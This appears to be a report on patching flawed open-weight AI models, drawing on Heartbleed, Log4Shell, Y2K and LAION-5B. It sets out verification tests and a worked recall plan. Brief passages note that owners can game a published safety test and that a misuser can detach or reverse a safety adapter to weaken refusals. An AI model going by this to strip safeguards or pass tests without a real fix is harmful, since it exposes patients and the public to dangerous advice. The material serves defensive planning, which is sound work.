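Fully repairing Heartbleed also meant creating a new key, getting a new certificate for it and revoking the old certificate, because an attacker might already have stolen the site's key. For about a month, Durumeric and colleagues tracked the popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April. The figures below are their percentages converted to counts per 1,000 of these sites.

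| Step | Sites out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Patched the flaw | 730 |
| Replaced the certificate | 101 |
| Replaced the certificate and changed the key | 87 |
| Replaced the certificate and revoked the old one | 19 |

The other 14 of the 101 sites that replaced their certificates kept the old key, so anyone who had stolen it could still use it. By the simplest measure, 73 percent of these sites were fixed, but at most 1.9 percent had taken every step. The second figure overstates the danger, because attackers had probably not stolen a key from most of them.

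These were also the slower owners, because the group excluded anyone who had patched in the first two days. Zhang and colleagues included the faster ones by developing a way to recognise servers that had once run a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, even if the owner had since patched it. They wrongly identified only 1.9 percent. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced about 27 percent of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13 percent. These figures are higher than those of Durumeric and colleagues, partly because they include the faster owners and partly because they count certificates instead of sites.

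Durumeric and colleagues found that owners patched Heartbleed faster than a 2008 flaw in Debian's version of OpenSSL, but replaced their certificates more slowly. The Debian version had generated keys from such a small set that attackers could try them all. The researchers suspect that owners replaced certificates faster in 2008 because the Debian keys were definitely unsafe, while a Heartbleed key was unsafe only if somebody had stolen it.

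A model repair can also be incomplete. A clinic might patch the model behind its website but leave an older compressed copy on its tablets, or keep using leaflets that the flawed model wrote. The developer's notice should list every step of the repair, and a survey of owners should ask about each one separately.

### What is left of Log4Shell

Five years after Log4Shell, the best regular evidence comes from Log4j downloads from Maven Central. Vulnerable versions made up nearly half of these downloads in January 2022, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, and one in four that December, according to Cloud Wars. SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives 13 percent for 2024.

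About 13 percent of downloads were still vulnerable in 2025. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* counted roughly 40 million vulnerable downloads out of nearly 300 million that year, and Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* later raised the number to more than 42 million. The share ranged from 8 percent in France and Brazil to 28 percent in China and 29 percent in India.

News reports often confuse downloads with installations. SC Media's *Widespread Log4Shell compromise lingers, report finds* describes Sonatype's 13 percent, a share of downloads, as a share of installations. One build system may download the same old file hundreds of times a day, while a hospital that never updated its booking application downloads nothing but still has the flaw. According to Sonatype, the three largest cloud providers account for over 86 percent of Maven Central's downloads, so a few automated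 systems can have a large effect on the figures. The 13 percent shows that people are still building software with the flaw, but it doesn't measure how many old installations remain.

Counts of applications come closer to measuring what remains unfixed, but they disagree. Slater-Robins's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites findings from two security companies. Contrast Security found in late 2024 that 12 percent of Java applications used a vulnerable version of Log4j. Veracode studied more than 38,000 applications in 2023 and found that 2.8 percent had the original flaw. Another 3.8 percent used version 2.17.0, which has a later and less severe flaw, and 32 percent used Log4j 1, an older generation that Apache no longer repairs. The unfixed share in Veracode's study therefore ranges from 2.8 to 38.6 percent, depending on which flaws are counted.

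Attackers are still looking for these systems. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from an Active Network Telescope*, monitored 209 internet addresses in India that offered no services, so anything that arrived there was unsolicited. Between December 2021 and October 2025, they recorded the highest monthly peak of Log4Shell attempts in 2023 and the next highest in 2025. But a few sources produced most of the traffic in the busiest periods. In 2023, for example, the large volume of traffic from Poland came from three addresses. Scanning also takes so little effort that attackers can keep doing it even if nearly every target is safe. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how many systems remain vulnerable.

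Some attempts to exploit Log4Shell still succeed. The Russian news report *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an intruder using this "five-year-old hole" to break into servers holding 6.8 million documents. Investigators had not found signs that the intruder copied them in bulk.

In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in systems for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". The forecast looks sound so far. The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads halved between the end of 2022 and 2024, then stopped falling. Developers are still building new products with vulnerable versions in 2025, and customers will probably be running those products in 2030.

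### How far to trust owners' reports

Nobody could scan the world's computers for Y2K faults, so most information about readiness came from the people doing the repairs. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, national coordinators' forecasts were almost always more accurate than those of outside experts, who often dismissed the coordinators' reports as self-serving. The Center thought the coordinators had been cautious because people would hold them responsible if they promised too much.

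People who depended on a system could also be well informed about it. Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, correctly said that Russian supplies would not fail, though some outsiders worried that they would. Outsiders also often had old information, because organisations took weeks or months to collect and check figures before publishing them, and put repairs ahead of reports as the deadline approached. Many countries were therefore further along in late 1999 than their published figures suggested.

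This favourable account comes from a body that worked with the coordinators and made similar forecasts itself. The outcome was also a poor test of whether the coordinators' reports were true, because places that had done little work had few serious failures too. A coordinator who wrongly reported that every system was ready could still have made an accurate forecast. The centre's evidence supports asking the people closest to a system what will happen to it, but it doesn't show that they repaired everything they said they had.

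The coordinators also knew that on 1 January 2000 everyone would see whether they had been right. The owner of a flawed model faces no such date. If a clinic wrongly reports that its model no longer gives dangerous advice, nobody may find out until a patient is hurt, or even then. Owners' reports are still useful for private copies, but they should include details an inspector could check, such as the version installed, the date and the test results.

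### Checking a repaired model

Someone has to check that a model has the fix and that the fix works. The easiest way to check for a file is to compare its fingerprint with the one the developer published. Changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint. This works well for a safety adapter or a corrected base model, which should be identical for every owner. Checking the developer's signature also works.

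An owner who adds a weight difference to a fine-tuned model ends up with a file unlike anyone else's, so the developer can't publish its fingerprint in advance. But if the old and new versions are both available, a checker can subtract one from the other:

new derivative − old derivative = g × published weight difference

Here g is the strength the owner chose. The two sides should match at every weight, apart from small rounding errors. If the owner has compressed the model, the checker should compare the versions from before compression.

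Someone can download an adapter and never load it, so the checker has to look at the settings of the running program, then test how the model behaves.

How many requests a behaviour test needs depends on how rare the dangerous answers are. If a share p of the relevant requests produces one, and the tester tries n requests chosen independently:

chance of missing the flaw = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one request in 50 produces a dangerous answer, a tester needs about 150 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If one in 1,000 does, the tester needs about 3,000. Fifty rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 50 different questions, because the model is likely to respond to the rewordings in the same way.

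Testers can avoid the mistake in the Heartbleed scanner by recording "no result" when a request times out or the answer is empty or incoherent. Otherwise a broken model would get an excellent safety score. Testers should also keep some questions unpublished, because an owner who has the whole test can train the model to pass it, or set a filter to block exactly those questions, without fixing anything else.

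A passing result applies only to the version the tester examined. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a clinic that patches its model in March and trains it on new patient letters in June needs to test it again. The tester can record the model's fingerprint with the result. If the model's fingerprint later differs from the recorded one, the result is out of date. Owners should also retest after changing the program, prompt template or filter.

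How much of this an outsider can do depends on where the model is.

| Where the copy is | What an outsider can check | What the outsider can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| On a public model page | The files and how they behave | Whether people who downloaded the old version have replaced it |
| Behind a public chatbot | The answers | Whether the weights or a filter made them safe, and whether every user gets the same model |
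| On a private server or laptop | Nothing without the owner's help | Whether the copy exists at all |

An owner can publish the fingerprint of a private model, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches the model in use. An auditor could calculate the fingerprint on the owner's machine and run the behaviour tests there. Even then, the auditor couldn't prove that the owner had deleted every older copy.

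### Copies that nobody will fix

Some owners have no practical way to install a fix. Durumeric and colleagues found Heartbleed in 74 kinds of device and software package, including printers, security cameras, firewalls and a payment system for pizza shops. The owner of such a device usually depends on its manufacturer for an update, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Graham expected the number of vulnerable machines to fall slowly over the next decade as people replaced old equipment, with thousands still vulnerable at the end. A model built into a toy or an information kiosk could stay in use just as long.

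Sonatype reports that more than 81,000 versions of open-source packages have known flaws and no longer get fixes. It prepared this analysis with HeroDevs, which sells support for such software and so benefits from concern about it. About 14 percent of the Log4j packages affected by Log4Shell are now unsupported.

Sonatype found that about 95 percent of vulnerable downloads already had a safer version available, and only about 0.5 percent had none. The remaining cases are harder to fix than these figures suggest, because the count includes software such as version 2.6 of commons-lang, a common Java library, whose users would have to rewrite much of their code to move to the repaired version. The owner of a heavily fine-tuned model faces similar work if the only fix is a new base model. A fix exists in such cases, but many owners will never have the resources to adopt it.

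Abandoned models and private downloads are harder still, since nobody may be reading the notices. Withdrawing the original does little about either, as LAION-5B shows. LAION, a German non-profit, released this dataset of more than five billion links to images, with captions, in 2022, and developers used it to train image models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding over 1,000 confirmed links to images of child sexual abuse in it, and LAION took the dataset offline.

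In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists held by child protection organisations. People who had the original could compare the two versions and delete from their copy any links missing from the new one. LAION had also removed many harmless links, so the comparison did not show which links led to illegal images.

The cleaned version could only help people who chose to use it. Others still had the old list, and some had already downloaded the images. Developers had also trained models on the data, and removing links afterwards did not change those models' weights. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Runway, which had published it on Hugging Face, took down its page in August 2024, but other people had copies, and one group reposted it there under a different account. Its many derivatives also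 remained.

Old copies of LAION-5B contained links instead of images. If a website removed an illegal image, the link to it stopped working in every copy, including those whose owners had never heard of the problem. A downloaded model has everything it needs in its own files, so removing an image from a website doesn't affect the model.

The owner of a device that can't take an update can disconnect it, put a filter in front of it or replace it. For an abandoned model, hubs and programs can leave their warnings in place, and the developer can keep the notice, fix and test online for years, because somebody may start using an old download long after the campaign ends.

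None of these measures will work on someone who keeps an unsafe copy on purpose. If the model can help that person make a weapon, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as suppliers who check who is buying dangerous materials. A developer who still sees unfixed copies after two years should estimate how many are in use and how much harm they could do, then decide whether another round of messages would help more than that outside protection.

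## A worked plan for one model family

Suppose a pharmacist reports that an open-weight model sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The developer confirms the fault and finds 300 derivatives that share it. The case and all its numbers are invented. The most important assumption is that 20 of the derivatives account for 90 percent of use.

The developer has built a small adapter that corrects the advice. Under Plan A, the developer writes to the owners of all 300 derivatives, and 40 percent install the adapter, whatever the size of their model. Under Plan B, its engineers work directly with the owners of the 20 most-used derivatives, and 80 percent of those owners install the adapter. The other 280 owners see only a public notice, and 10 percent of them install the adapter. These installation rates are also assumptions.

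| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed on the 20 largest | 8 | 16 |
| Installed on the other 280 | 112 | 28 |
| All models | 120 (40%) | 44 (15%) |
| Share of use | 40% | 73% |

If the models within each group get equal use, Plan B covers 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 percent of use. That is nearly twice as much use as Plan A covers, although Plan A reaches nearly three times as many models. The 40 percent assumed for Plan A is also optimistic, since only 20 to 30 percent of website owners usually fix a flaw after a notice.

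The developer can send letters and also have its engineers help the 20 largest owners. Finding contact details for 300 owners would take about six hours, at 75 seconds each. If the letters persuaded 40 percent of the smaller owners, the two efforts together would bring the adapter to 128 models and 76 percent of use. That is 84 more models than Plan B, but only 3 more percentage points of use. The letters are worth sending, but the engineers should keep helping the largest owners rather than chase replies.

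### From installed to repaired

Some owners will install the wrong adapter. This example assumes that the developer released two versions of the base model a few months apart, that both have the flaw, and that each needs its own adapter. It also assumes that the developer identifies the right version for 95 percent of the derivatives.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a model's weights at fixed positions and compares them with samples from 37 base models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it takes about two minutes and reads at most 300 megabytes of the full 15 gigabytes. After adding its own two versions to the comparison set, the developer could check all 300 derivatives in about ten hours.

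The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. Thirteen models is a small sample, and a tool that is right only 80 percent of the time would still get all 13 right about one time in 18. Closely related versions are the hardest case. The tool reports a tie when a model matches two of them equally well, which can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B.

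It can also help with merges, where the correction has to match the flawed parent's share of the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated shares of 37, 35 and 29 percent for one merge whose maker had published 36, 34 and 30. But someone has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares.

The adapter will also fail on some of the models it fits. The plan is based on the assumption that 80 percent of patched models pass the developer's test, but the evidence for any figure is thin. Han and Takahashi's patch raised the overall scores of five of eight small Llama derivatives, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 25 to 90 percent. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a Llama model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples gave 99 percent safe answers after receiving the older patch RESTA, but one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from a different dataset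 gave 8 percent.

Finally, some owners will retrain their models and lose the repair. If 90 percent of the repaired models still have it on day 90, about two-thirds of the installations end in a lasting repair (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684).

| Still counted after each loss | Plan A: models | Plan A: use | Plan B: models | Plan B: use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner installed an adapter | 120 | 40% | 44 | 73% |
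| It was the right adapter (95%, assumed) | 114 | 38% | 42 | 69% |
| The patched model passed its test (80%, assumed) | 91 | 30% | 33 | 55% |
| The repair was still there on day 90 (90%, assumed) | 82 | 27% | 30 | 50% |

A developer that counted installations under Plan B would report 73 percent of use as fixed when the true figure was 50 percent. Both figures leave out derivatives that nobody has found. If those derivatives accounted for a fifth of the family's total use, Plan B would have fixed 40 percent of that total.

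### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also assumptions, but they roughly follow the evidence. For example, the range for patches runs from the low end of what the Llama result allows to about what Li and colleagues achieved with their own adapter.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Use repaired under Plan B |
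|---|---|---|---|
| Patched models that pass the test | 80% | 25–95% | 16–59% |
| Largest 20 owners who install | 80% | 50–95% | 31–59% |
| Use that belongs to the largest 20 | 90% | 50–95% | 31–52% |
| Repaired models that keep the fix | 90% | 70–100% | 39–55% |
| Derivatives matched to the right version | 95% | 80–100% | 42–53% |
| Other 280 owners who install | 10% | 0–40% | 49–52% |

The patch's success rate affects the result most because it is the least certain of the rates. It is also one of the easiest to check, since the developer can download public derivatives and test the adapter on them before asking owners to do anything. If only half of the derivatives pass, Plan B would repair 31 percent of use, and the engineers would do better to improve the adapter than to persuade owners to install it.

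Patch success does not affect the choice between the plans, however, as long as it is the same for both, and neither do the other two losses. Plan B repairs more use than Plan A if the largest 20 derivatives account for more than about 43 percent of use. If they account for 90 percent, Plan B repairs more as long as at least nine of their owners install the adapter.

The developer therefore needs to know which derivatives people use. Lambert and Brand warn in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that download counts are only a rough guide. Before choosing its 20, the developer should ask hosting services how many requests each derivative handles. It should also check how use is divided among the 20. If one derivative had 30 percent of the family's use, its owner's refusal would leave more use without the fix than the refusals of all 280 small owners together.

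### When one unfixed copy is enough

Share of use is the right measure for bad dosage advice. But if the flaw lets the model help someone make a biological weapon, one unrepaired copy may be enough to cause the harm. Plan A leaves 218 of the known derivatives unrepaired, and Plan B leaves 270. Even if each of the 300 owners independently had a 99 percent chance of making a lasting repair, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰).

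Someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model can also detach the adapter. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the direction of their patch could weaken a model's refusals, so publishing the adapter may help that person.

In this case the developer should do five things differently:

- **Keep the details private.** It should give the test prompts and the adapter only to hosting services and a few trusted testers, and leave the dangerous subject out of any public notice.
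- **Start with services that run the model for other people.** Their users cannot detach an adapter or switch off a filter, so a repair there does block people who lack the skill or equipment to run a copy themselves.
- **Ask hubs to restrict the base model and every derivative that fails the test, however few downloads it has.** This mainly deters casual users.
- **Warn people who can block the harm outside the model.** For a biological weapon, these include the companies that make DNA to order, which can check what customers are asking for.
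- **Find out whether other models give the same help.** According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If a misuser can simply switch to another family, repairing this one achieves little, and the developer should bring in the other developers and put more effort into protection outside the models.

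The developer also needs to measure progress by how hard it is to find a working unsafe copy, rather than by how many owners have installed the fix. It could give a tester with ordinary computer skills one day each month to look for one. If the tester succeeds within an hour every time, the campaign has not made access much harder.

The developer has much more control over its next model. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.AI opened it to more people through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The developer can still fix a flaw centrally if it is found in the first two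 stages.

Few developers have reported taking such steps. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none of the documents mentioned a staged release or training that makes safeguards harder to remove.

### From day 0 to day 90

The checklist below is for the dosage flaw, where the harm is accidental. An incident lead runs the campaign. A safety reviewer who did not build the adapter decides whether the adapter is good enough and can withdraw it without anyone's approval. The dates and thresholds are assumed, and a developer should adjust them to how dangerous the flaw is.

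| Day | Who decides | What the developer does and publishes | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incident lead | Has two testers reproduce the flaw. Publishes nothing yet. | Both testers succeed. If the flaw could help someone cause serious harm on purpose, the lead switches to the misuse plan. |
| 2 | Incident lead | Publishes a warning, the affected versions and a temporary filter. Asks the hub to show the warning across the family. | The owners of the 20 largest derivatives have the warning. |
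| 7 | Incident lead | Publishes the list of known derivatives and asks owners to correct it. | The lead has confirmed the parent of each of the largest 20. |
| 14 | Safety reviewer | Tests the adapter on the largest 20 and on 20 others chosen at random. Sends owners their results. | At least 16 in each group pass. Otherwise the engineers revise the adapter and repeat the test. |
| 21 | Safety reviewer | Reviews a week's trial by three large owners, then publishes the signed adapter, the test kit and the results for each model. | The trial found no serious fault. The lead writes to all 300 owners, and engineers start helping the largest 20. |
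| 35 | Incident lead | Sends one reminder and phones any large owner who has not replied. | Ten days pass. |
| 45 | Incident lead | Publishes the shares of models, owners and use repaired so far. | If repaired models have less than half of the use, the lead asks hubs and hosting services to offer patched versions first. |
| 60 | Safety reviewer | Retests the repaired public models and asks private owners for their results. | If more than 10 percent have lost the fix, the lead tells all owners to retest after any further training. |
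| 90 | Both | Publishes the final counts and a list of the largest derivatives still unrepaired. | The lead and the reviewer decide whether to stop. |

On day 0 the testers need to know exactly what the pharmacist was using. During the design of FLARE-AI, developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and how the person accessed it, while most reporting forms collect only its name. For an open-weight model, the report should also record whether the copy was compressed and which prompt template it used.

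A derivative passes on day 14 if it gives no dangerous dose in 300 varied requests, still answers harmless medical questions, and does its owner's normal work about as well as before. With no failures in 300 independent requests, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. The sample of 20 smaller models gives a much rougher estimate. If 16 pass, the share of all 280 that would pass could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, so small owners still need to run the test themselves.

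The reviewer should withdraw the adapter the same day if it causes a new kind of dangerous advice in even one model, or if more than 5 percent of the owners who installed it report that it broke their model's main task. If the fault affects only one kind of derivative, such as heavily compressed copies, the reviewer can withdraw it for that kind alone. The withdrawal notice should identify the faulty version by its fingerprint, explain how to remove it and tell owners to switch the filter back on. Some owners will have merged the adapter into their weights and can't detach it, so the day 21 instructions should tell everyone to keep a copy of the old model.

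On day 90, the developer can stop contacting owners if none of the largest 20 is still working on the repair and the past month's work raised the repaired share of use by less than 2 percentage points. It should keep the warning, the adapter and the test kit online. If a large owner has refused the repair and its model still gives dangerous doses, the developer should take the case to the service that hosts the model or to a health regulator instead of sending another reminder. It should resume contacting owners if a new derivative with the flaw becomes one of the 20 most used.
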